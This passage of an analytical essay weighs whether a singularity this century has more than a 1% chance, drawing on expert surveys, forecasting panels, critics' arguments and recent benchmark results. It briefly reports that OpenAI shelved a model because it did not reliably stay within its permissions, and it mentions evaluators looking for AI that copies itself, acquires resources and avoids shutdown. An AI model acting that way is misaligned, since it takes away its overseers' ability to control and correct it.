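Such views were common even when Tegmark wrote. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe their 2012–2013 survey of four groups of experts. They used an easier test, which a machine passes if it can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such a machine by some date between 2040 and 2050, and 90% by 2075.

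### Forecasting panels and public forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. Its members include computer scientists, economists, people from industry and policy researchers, as well as "superforecasters", who have very good records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitics.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts for AGI from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the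 experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Someone who held exactly these views would therefore give AGI a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance by 2050, and her overall chance would reach 50% some years later. The question also depends on when panelists will agree that AGI has arrived, so a member who expected AGI in 2045 but thought her colleagues would take ten years to admit it should answer 2055.

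The panel also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040, on a scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is comparable to agriculture, and level 10 to the rise of humans. Experts gave level 10 an average chance of 11%, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Among LEAP's published answers, these are the closest to a direct estimate for a singularity. The match isn't exact, because a change that large need not involve machines improving themselves. A few very high answers can also raise an average. Still, both figures are well above 1%, even though they cover only the years to 2040.

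Public forecasts tend to be earlier. In late July 2026, the median date on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, was October 2032 for the "first general AI system", based on about 1,900 forecasters. The test includes assembling a model car and holding a long conversation with a judge who is trying to identify the system as a machine. The median date for a "weakly general" system, which has to pass easier tests, was August 2028.

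The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes automated within a few years. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had since moved his dates later, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him in November as expecting the intelligence explosion "in 2027 after all". He is forecasting the explosion itself, which goes further than the developments covered by the LEAP and Metaculus questions. The magazine notes that even most people who worry about AI catastrophe expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

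Some researchers think human-level AI is already here, if it is defined loosely enough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. About 22% said that people have already built AGI, meaning a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and only 4% said that it can't be built. The sample is small, and the article doesn't show that it is representative.

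### What researchers expect after human-level AI

All these dates concern the first factor, p(H). There is less evidence on p(S|H), the chance that a singularity follows. AI Impacts has asked three questions about it, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers from the 2016 survey.

In one question, respondents say how likely this argument is to be broadly correct: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and within five years this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster.

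| Answer | Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 12% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 17% |
| About even | 41–60% | 21% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 26% |

The other two questions assume that high-level machine intelligence exists. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years after it arrives, and an 80% chance within thirty. The middle half of the answers for two years ran from 5% to 50%. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%.

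Müller and Bostrom had asked a similar question, and their median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and 75% within thirty years. So most of these experts expected superintelligence eventually but thought a sudden jump to it was unlikely. Much of the probability falls between two and thirty years after human level, and the surveys do not show how much of that falls in the first few years, which would count as rapid on the definition used here.

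More recent evidence comes from a very small pilot study by FRI and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR (2025) questioned 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters about a more than threefold increase in the rate of AI progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the median expert saw a 20% chance of six years' progress happening in two within the next few years. The superforecasters' median was 8%. The estimate rose to 18%, presumably among the superforecasters, in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. A tripling that lasts two years would be far short of an intelligence explosion, but a forecaster who gives it an 8% chance within a few years would need definite reasons to think that anything larger is nearly impossible by 2100.

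### The risk of extinction

The survey figure that newspapers quote most often is about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites headlines from January 2024 that reported researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, although the survey questions were broader than that.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked one group of survey respondents for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the human species. The median answer was 5%. It was also 5% for a second group, who were asked the same question about the next 100 years, and 10% for a third, who were asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The means ranged from 14% to 19%. In a separate question, respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to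 extremely bad, and the median for "extremely bad" was 5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that, depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

The median for the first version rose to 10% in the 2024 survey. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high probabilities. When AI Impacts pooled the answers of 1,489 people across the three versions, 51% of them gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

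These numbers roughly measure the chance that a singularity happens and leads to catastrophe, plus the chance of an equally bad disaster from weaker AI. They aren't estimates of p(C|S), because the questions don't assume a singularity. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of people permanently losing control of the world to AI can hardly put the chance of a singularity this century below 1%, unless she thinks fairly ordinary machines could take control or that it would happen after 2100.

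Forecasters outside the field have given much lower figures. According to an article Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI, the institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, debated catastrophic risks for four months. The AI experts' median for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% and the superforecasters' was about 0.4%, and the debate did little to narrow the gap.

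FRI then tried to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They read and discussed each other's arguments, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group's forecast changed much. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

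The institute considered whether participants had failed to engage, misunderstood each other, or expected different things in the next few years, but none of these explained much of the gap. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would discover AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point on average. The two groups disagreed mainly about the longer run and about more general questions, such as how quickly societies change and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs, and a few weeks of discussion will rarely change someone's mind about those.

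Yet both groups thought that AI able to outperform people in nearly all economically important areas was very likely by 2100. Their dispute was almost entirely about what would follow. Even the sceptics' 0.12% is compatible with a chance of a singularity above 1%. A sceptic who thinks that one singularity in ten would end in catastrophe, and that no other kind of AI catastrophe is possible, should put the chance of a singularity at 1.2%.

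### Who answers, and how good are their forecasts?

Nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. If people who think about superhuman AI are more willing to answer a survey about it, the results will exaggerate how seriously the field takes it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that researchers in a field may be optimistic about what it can achieve. In 2023, AI Impacts compared the response rates of different groups and found that most were similar. That makes bias from things like seniority and location less likely, but it can't rule out a difference in opinion, because nobody knows what the people who did not answer think.

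The survey also has a bias in the other direction. Portfolio reports that it probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. Those researchers know the most about the newest systems, but their careers and often their shares depend on AI's success.

Publishing on machine learning doesn't make someone an expert on the distant future. In an online discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one participant defends the survey but notes that its paper stresses how few respondents had thought at length about AI's long-term effects. The people who have thought about it most, such as Kokotajlo, are often those who already found the idea alarming. No group is both well informed about the question and free of this selection effect.

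Even experts on the same panel disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. A panel with a median forecast of 80% can include some experts who say 20% and others who say 99%.

The forecasters' record can be checked only on short-term questions, where they have tended to underestimate what AI would be able to do. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

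The LEAP panel made a similar mistake in 2026. FRI asked for the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. The median forecast left room for only 18 more minutes of improvement in over seven months. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, FRI's own article on an earlier round of the panel, judged that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

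This is a reason to raise estimates of p(H) somewhat, or at least to make the dates earlier. It is a much weaker reason to change estimates of p(S|H), because a forecaster could underestimate progress on every benchmark and still be right that human-level AI would not transform the world in a few years. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within months or a couple of years, and no one has a track record on questions about 2100.

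### Staying below one percent

The median LEAP expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2101. If human-level AI has that chance, a singularity has less than a 1% chance only if the last two of Nielsen's three steps have a combined chance below 1.25% (0.01 ÷ 0.8). That limit rises to 2% if human-level AI has a 50% chance, roughly what the occupation question suggests, and to 5% if it has a 20% chance, which is Davidson's figure.

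The table compares these limits with two answers from 2016 on the chance that machines would be vastly better than people within two years of reaching human level. The median answer was 10%, and the lower quartile was 1%.

| Chance of human-level AI | The rest must stay below | Singularity, if the rest is 10% | Singularity, if the rest is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 2% | 5% | 0.5% |
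| 20% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |

The median answer is above 1% in every row, but it doesn't account for the possibility that vastly better machines would not transform the world. If they had only a 20% chance of transforming it, the lowest that Nielsen considered reasonable, the 8% would fall to 1.6%, the 5% to 1%, and the 2% to 0.4%. On the other hand, the two-year limit excludes an explosion that takes four or five years, which would still count as a singularity.

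At least a quarter of the respondents gave 1% or less, which would put a singularity below 1% in every row. So a sizeable minority of AI researchers hold the sceptical view. Their true share may be larger. If sceptics were half as likely as others to answer the survey, it would be about 40%, because each sceptic who answered would represent twice as many people as each other respondent. The answers also date from 2016, and views may well have changed since then. AI Impacts (2022) kept a block of questions on the intelligence explosion in its later questionnaire.

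The figures in the table show what a single person with those two beliefs should conclude. They are not what the median researcher believes about a singularity, because medians of separate questions can't simply be multiplied or added. In the 2016 survey, for example, each respondent's chances for the five long-run outcomes had to add up to 100%, but the medians were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, which add up to only 80%.

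Multiplying the median answers to two questions can overstate the median chance of a singularity. For example, one researcher might give human-level AI a 90% chance, and a singularity a 1% chance if human-level AI arrives. A second might give 80% and 10%, and a third 1% and 50%. The medians, 80% and 10%, multiply to 8%. But the researchers' own chances of a singularity are 0.9%, 8% and 0.5%, so the median is 0.9%, and two of the three are below Tegmark's 1% threshold.

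Averages have a similar problem. Suppose one researcher gives human-level AI a 90% chance and a takeoff after it a 30% chance, while another gives 10% and 2%. The averages are 50% and 16%, with a product of 8%. But multiplying each researcher's two numbers first gives 27% and 0.2%, which average 13.6%. The product of the averages is too low because the researcher who thinks human-level AI is more likely also thinks a takeoff is more likely. If that researcher thought a takeoff was less likely than the other did, the product would be too high. To measure beliefs about a singularity, a survey has to either ask about it directly or get both numbers from each person and multiply them before combining answers.

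## Why do some critics think superhuman AI will not arrive this century?

The researchers who gave AI Impacts the most sceptical answers did not have to explain them. Critics who have published their reasons mostly reject the first step towards a singularity, the arrival of human-level AI. A few argue that no computer could ever match a human mind. Others believe that nobody has a good reason to build such a machine, or that AI lacks something essential and will continue to lack it for a very long time.

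An objection to human-level AI could bring the chance of a singularity below 1% without showing that human-level AI is nearly impossible. If human-level AI had a 10% chance of leading to a singularity, the objection would only have to bring the chance of human-level AI this century below 10%. But it would have to hold for the 74 years to the end of the century, and few of the best-known critics have claimed that their objections will hold that long.

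### Could a computer match a mind at all?

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that mathematicians do something no computer can do. He started from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent set of axioms and rules, F, that a computer could apply mechanically and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement about whole numbers, G, that is true but has no proof within F. Penrose then supposed that one such F captures everything a certain mathematician can establish. She trusts her own reasoning, so she believes that F is consistent, and from this she can see that G is true. She has therefore established something that F cannot prove, which contradicts the supposition. Penrose concluded that no such F captures everything she can establish and that her insight is not computation.

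The argument's weak point is its assumption that she knows F is consistent. Without that knowledge, she can conclude from Gödel's theorem only that G is true if F is consistent, and a computer can prove that conditional statement too. If F described her whole way of reasoning, it would be enormously long, and she might not recognize it as her own. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so F might be inconsistent. Most logicians who have examined the argument reject it for reasons like these.

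Penrose's argument at least concerns capability, because it implies that machines will fail at something people can do. But this failure seems unlikely to matter, since designing a better chip doesn't require settling Gödel statements about one's own mind. And if brains owe their insight to a physical process that no computer can imitate, as Penrose believes, engineers might one day build devices that use the same process.

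In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions, and he follows the rules to write answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. In Searle's view, a computer running a program is in the same position, because it also only follows rules for manipulating symbols. Many philosophers reply that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese even though the man alone does not.

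A forecaster doesn't need to settle that dispute, because Searle's story assumes the answers are perfect. A room that gave perfect answers about chip design would help design chips whether or not anything in it understood them. Searle distinguished strong AI from weak AI. *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* describes strong AI as thinking, understanding and being conscious because of the program it runs, and weak AI as only simulating intelligent behaviour. Weak AI would suffice for a singularity if it simulated the behaviour of brilliant engineers well enough.

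An essay on the website Afflictor combines Penrose's argument with one against conscious machines. The author argues that if running a program were enough for consciousness, countless minds would exist in every object, even a cup of tea, because someone could interpret the changing states of almost anything as the steps of a program. This may be a good reason to doubt that a computer could be conscious, but it is no reason to doubt what a computer could do.

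Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objects to the idea of superhuman intelligence itself. On his blog, The Technium, he writes that people picture intelligence as a ladder, with animals on the lower rungs, humans higher up and AI above them. He considers this ladder as mythical as the ladder of evolution. Kelly is probably right that intelligence has no single scale, but superintelligence doesn't need one, since people can compare themselves with a machine one task at a time. In chess, for example, a program can beat every human player.

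None of these arguments comes close to justifying a probability below 1%. Someone who gave Penrose even odds of being right, and who thought the kind of insight he describes was necessary for superhuman AI, would only halve her estimate. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen expected anyone who went as low as 1% to have an insight into human thought that Penrose's argument doesn't provide.

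### Would anyone want to build it?

Bruce Sterling thought nothing would cause superhuman AI, though he didn't argue that it was impossible. He told Edge (2013) that a singularity had no business model and no major power group behind it, and that "nobody who matters sees any reason to create one". He said that Google, as a commercial enterprise, would not finance the end of the human era. He added that computer hardware was not accelerating out of control and that machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s.

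Technologies need people to pay for them. By 1970 astronauts had walked on the Moon and a supersonic airliner had flown, but both programmes later ended for lack of money rather than knowledge. Superhuman AI might also lack funding if ordinary software met everyone's needs.

Sterling's critics thought he was wrong about the incentives even then. Dvorsky (2013), in *Bruce Sterling Thinks Artificial Intelligence Has Jumped the Shark*, collected several replies. The journalist Kevin Drum wrote that if true AI never came, it would be because it was beyond human technology, not because nobody could see how to make money from it. Dvorsky added that one leading researcher had valued the step from keyword search to real question-answering at about a trillion dollars. He also expected the Pentagon to refuse to let other countries get a head start, and scientists to keep working on AI out of curiosity.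 *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that Vinge had made a similar argument twenty years earlier, expecting the advantages of superintelligent machines to be so great that people would stop at nothing to be first.

Thirteen years later, Sterling's claim about money looks badly wrong. Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). Some of this pays for things like warehouses, but most of the increase is for AI data centres. The total is more than 2% of American GDP. Tegmark wanted his 1% spent on study, though, whereas these companies are mostly paying to make AI more powerful and to sell it.

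Sterling claimed that nobody who mattered would want to try to bring about a singularity. Heavy spending on AI doesn't disprove this, because the companies could be buying capacity only for chatbots and coding tools, but several of them have declared larger aims. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind, whose founders wanted to "solve intelligence", the year after Sterling wrote. OpenAI's charter commits it to trying to build AGI, and Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set itself the target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It may well miss that date, but machines that do AI research are the beginning of Good's intelligence explosion, so at least one large company plans to take the first step.

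Some heads of AI companies have also started to worry about going too fast. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) reports that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that Musk, who controls xAI, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed and implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

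Amodei's colleague Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, had explained in May why the laboratories carry on despite such worries. In a lecture at Oxford, he said that commercial and geopolitical rivalry between companies and countries overshadows the danger to the species. He thought a coordinated global slowdown would probably be good, but that the race would continue without one. This is close to Vinge's prediction. Fisher and Severini point out that belief in transformative AI feeds the competition, because anyone who expects the first builder to gain an enormous advantage has a reason to hurry.

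These statements are good evidence of the laboratories' goals but weaker evidence of what they can achieve, because an executive who calls his product dangerously powerful is also advertising it.

Sterling's two technical claims have held up better. Hardware has not escaped human control, and its growth still depends on how much money people choose to spend. Nobody has shown that a machine is self-aware, though Dvorsky was right that a singularity wouldn't require self-awareness. Sterling also borrowed a phrase from Vinge to predict "a glut of technical riches never properly absorbed". The ordinary economic growth of 2026 is consistent with that prediction so far.

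### Sterling's later views

Sterling has become more surprised by AI but has not become a believer. In a 2023 Newsweek essay about the excitement over chatbots, he gave first place for "sheer beastly weirdness" to Roko's Basilisk, an imaginary future AI that punishes people who got in the way of its creation. Boing Boing's *cyberpunk legend bruce sterling tackles the rise of artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes a passage that compares the open development of AI to Mardi Gras, with crowds of volunteers building at "fantastic speed" and nobody feeling responsible for the result. He treated the excitement as a craze like earlier ones online, except that the people building the technology had joined in.

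By 2025 he was separating the technology from the business around it. In *State of the World 2025*, his annual online conversation with the writer Jon Lebkowsky, he said that "slop", the flood of poor AI-generated text and pictures, was a business practice and not inherent in AI. He noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had won a Nobel Prize for work that was not slop.

A year later, in *State of the World 2026 with Bruce Sterling and Jon Lebkowsky*, he admitted that he "didn't anticipate at all" a world full of "people-like statistical-parrot entities" that could talk, see, translate and make jokes. The trend felt to him like a collective hallucination from which people might wake up. He also complained that American science fiction had become a way to support stock bubbles, in which companies sell visions instead of products.

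In the same conversation, Sterling drew attention to a document that counts against his 2013 answer. A Chinese forum of scientists, university presidents and entrepreneurs had published ten visions of technology for 2049, the first of which was artificial superintelligence. Sterling considered the document "a manifesto" rather than propaganda or hype. It is modest evidence that a powerful group wants such machines, because the forum was not announcing a government programme and a participant other than Sterling and Lebkowsky searched for the full document without finding it. Sterling said that he had grown old and cynical waiting for such visions to come true.

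### Helpful tools instead of independent minds

In his 2011 essay *Three arguments against the singularity*, the science-fiction novelist Charles Stross argued that people would have to build human-level AI before superhuman AI, and that hardly anyone would want human-level AI. Human intelligence evolved to keep primates alive, and it comes with sleep, laziness, unstable moods and motives of its own. Stross did not want a self-driving car, for example, that argued with him about where to go. Customers want a machine that takes hints and does the work, so he expected people to build intelligent machines but stop short of building minds.

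Stross expected machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". Drawing on an idea from the novelist Karl Schroeder, he suggested that designers could give a machine a sense of self centred on its owner, so that it treated the owner's needs as its own. He thought such a machine would be very unlikely to improve itself for its own ends. He also thought that society might pass laws restricting research on conscious programs, as it has for research on human embryos, because switching one off could be murder.

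Much of this describes the AI products of 2026 quite well, since companies sell assistants and try hard to make them obedient. The novelist Ted Chiang goes further in an interview for Gamereactor's Norwegian article *Science fiction-forfatteren Ted Chiang har allerede avvist den romantiserte forestillingen*, where he calls generative AI a tool of corporate power rather than a thinking machine. Science fiction writers used to ask whether people should let a machine make their decisions, but he thinks the real question now is whether people should let Amazon make them.

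However, a machine does not need wishes of its own to help bring about a singularity. OpenAI's automated researcher would be a tool in Stross's sense, doing what its owners ask, and they would ask it to make better AI. In *Stross on Singularity*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that most thoughtful people who expect a singularity already assume that designers will try to make AI helpful, and that the ways AI differs from people have little bearing on when it will arrive or how fast it will improve. A reader of Stross's essay objected that it takes only a few people to build an independent mind, and that he could name half a dozen, including himself, who would do it tomorrow if they could.

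Building a machine to serve also doesn't guarantee that it will only serve. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI dropped the planned October 2026 release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

Stross wrote that he couldn't prove there would be no singularity, but that it would be unwise to live as if one would happen in his lifetime. A reader of Overcoming Bias quotes a comment in which he said he was "not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen" and was mainly tired of its fans. Someone could agree with all of this and still put the chance of a singularity this century well above 1%.

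### What might be missing

The philosopher Andy Clark (2013) answered the same Edge question as Tegmark and Sterling in *Super-A.I.s Won't Rule The World (Unless They Get Culture First)*. He accepted that machine learning was advancing quickly but thought culture was the decisive ingredient of human intelligence. Children play, go to school and learn from other people, in surroundings that earlier generations have refined to suit human brains. Even the ability to learn from others may be partly a cultural invention. A machine with vast amounts of data would still need a well-structured route through it, suited to how the machine learns and acts, before it could really understand the world. Clark saw nothing in AI that looked likely to provide such a route.

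Clark's argument more plausibly identifies a real problem than Sterling's does. Giving a program more data was not enough to produce the systems of 2026. Their developers first train them on an enormous record of human culture, then on examples of good answers, and then on long series of tasks with rewards for success. This could be called a crude form of the schooling Clark had in mind, though he might reply that it is still far from a culture of the machines' own. Either way, he described something people could work on, and he concluded only that nobody need fear superintelligent AI "anytime soon".

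Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves came much closer to a claim about the whole century. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they argued that a singularity would need not only faster hardware but also software as capable as a human mind, and that writing such software would require a deep scientific understanding of how people think. They thought progress toward that understanding would slow, because each discovery in such subjects reveals further complications and researchers need ever more specialized knowledge. They called this effect the "complexity brake". They expected people at the end of the century to still be wondering whether the singularity was near.

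The brake is real in neuroscience, where nobody can yet explain in detail how a brain produces a sentence. But AI researchers have largely avoided it by training networks to write, program and do mathematics without understanding how people do these things, and often without understanding how the networks do them either. So Allen and Greaves were probably wrong that progress had to wait for a theory of the mind. Their brake might still apply to AI research itself if each improvement makes the next one harder. That would affect what happens after human-level AI, and Thorstad (2024) makes this kind of argument against rapid self-improvement in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

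The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave a more general warning, accusing AI researchers of a "first step fallacy". *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* illustrates this with a monkey that gets a little nearer the Moon by climbing a tree but can never reach it that way. Likewise, progress on one kind of task may not be evidence that the same method can reach human-level AI.

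Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He wants machines to learn how the physical world responds to actions, and he left Meta in 2025 to found a company that works on this. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks reason unreliably and need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. He disputed that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (September 2026). The roboticist Rodney Brooks stresses how hard it is to deal with the physical world. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argued that robots won't learn to use their hands well from videos, because videos contain no information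 about touch.

### What the test results rule out

Two recent tests are relevant to these complaints. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems written by professional mathematicians. The ARC scores below come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), and the mathematics scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

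| Test | Best score at launch | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% |

The two mathematics scores are not strictly comparable, because the research group Epoch AI corrected the problems in between and reduced their number from 50 to 43. But the improvement is far too large to be explained by these changes. Astra later solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved.

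These results contradict the common prediction that systems descended from language models would only recombine what they had seen and fail at anything new. Anyone who took the 0.50% result in March as proof that these systems were fundamentally unable to learn unfamiliar rules was proved wrong within six months. Dreyfus's monkey seems a poor comparison for this kind of progress, though it might still fit the step from passing tests to doing ordinary work.

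LeCun's claim is harder to judge because today's systems add tools, memory and long training by trial and error to a language model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, but 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. If such a system reached human level, LeCun could fairly say that the language model alone had not done it, and his opponents could fairly reply that language models had been a step towards human-level AI.

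Marcus's complaint about unreliability still stands. Both tests have definite goals and correct answers, but much valuable work doesn't. A mathematician can check a proof, but a company that lets an AI system run its accounts may not notice an error for months. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. A system that its makers shelve because it exceeds its permissions can't yet replace a trusted employee. Brooks's complaint about hands also stands, but this report defines human-level AI by intellectual work only.

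### Not soon is not never

The limits of present methods are a weak reason to expect no superhuman AI by 2100, because researchers have changed methods several times since 1956 and LeCun is trying to change them again. He has often said that machines will eventually surpass people in every area of intelligence. Marcus was among the critics who rejected Sterling's answer in 2013, saying that Sterling's optimism had "little to do with reality". Later that year, in *Why We Should Think About the Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that machines would probably be smarter than people at almost everything before the end of the century. Neither man's views support a chance below 1%.

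Brooks expects a much longer wait. In Martin Ford's book of interviews, *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he named 2200 as the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. If the yearly chance were constant from 2018, the chance by 2100 would be about 27% (1 − 0.5^(82/182)). It would be lower if the yearly chance rose over time, as it might if most of the discoveries came late. But for the chance this century to be below 1%, nearly all of the 50% would have to fall in the twenty-second century.

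*Waiting for the Rapture*, a scornful IEEE Spectrum editorial about people who hope to upload their minds and live forever, accepts that the brain is "a very powerful and very odd computer" and that people will eventually re-create its functions in a machine. But it argues that people obsessed with their own deaths want this within 25 years, when it might take 400. It adds that Brooks and the consciousness researchers Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, both neuroscientists, are all confident that a machine will one day be conscious.

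Believers have also been bad at predicting dates. Fisher and Severini describe how the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated the growth of coal output and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Failures like this are a good reason to distrust predictions of a particular year, but a weaker reason to think superhuman AI won't arrive in the next three-quarters of a century.

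Of the critics discussed here, only Penrose and the team of Allen and Greaves gave reasons that would apply through 2100. Penrose's argument has a serious gap, and Allen and Greaves relied on an assumption about how people would have to build AI that has turned out to be mostly false.

### War, collapse or a ban

Something could also stop the research before it produces human-level AI. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes human progress as "a few fragile and improbable victories" that malice, stupidity and greed constantly threaten to undo. He notes that earlier civilizations collapsed one at a time, while a modern collapse could affect the whole planet and leave no survivors to start again.

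Let q be the chance of a singularity this century if nothing stops the research, and d the chance that something stops it until 2100. The overall chance is then (1 − d) × q. For this to fall below 1%, d must exceed 87.5% if q is 8%, 80% if q is 5%, and 50% if q is 2%. The disruptions in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's chain for 2100, which include regulation, war, pandemics and depressions, lower their estimate by about 28%. The same reduction would lower 8% to 5.7%. The AI Impacts forecasts leave out such disruptions and so should be reduced to account for them, but only a much larger reduction would bring them down to Tegmark's 1% threshold.

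A disaster would also have to halt research for a long time to lower the chance of human-level AI much. If the yearly chance is constant and adds up to 20% over the next 74 years, a war that halts all research for twenty of those years lowers the total only to 15%. War can also speed up research, as the Second World War did for computers and nuclear weapons.

An enforced ban could do more, because it could target exactly this research. It would have to cover every country able to train advanced AI and hold for decades while computing became cheaper and evasion easier. No such ban was close in October 2026. Amodei had asked for a slower pace, not a halt, and President Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). But opinion could change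 quickly after a serious accident. If there were a 50% chance of a ban that removed nine-tenths of the risk, an 8% chance of a singularity would fall to 4.4%.

A forecaster could put the chance below 1% if she were nearly certain of a lasting and effective ban. She would then be relying on governments to study the danger and act on it, which is what Tegmark wanted the money for.

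## Could human minds be copied into computers, and does a singularity depend on it?

Mind uploading, which the $400 billion article also cast doubt on, would be an unusual way to get human-level AI, because engineers would copy an existing intelligence instead of inventing one. Suppose they copied a talented chip designer. Her employer could run a thousand copies, perhaps thinking much faster than she does, and ask them to design better chips to run on. That might start the feedback Good described, so uploading is a possible route to a singularity. How much it adds to the probability of one depends on whether uploading can work and how likely a singularity is without it.

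### From a brain to a program

The standard account of how to copy a human mind into a computer is *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) that grew out of a workshop they held in Oxford with experts on neuroscience, scanning and computing. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), updates it.

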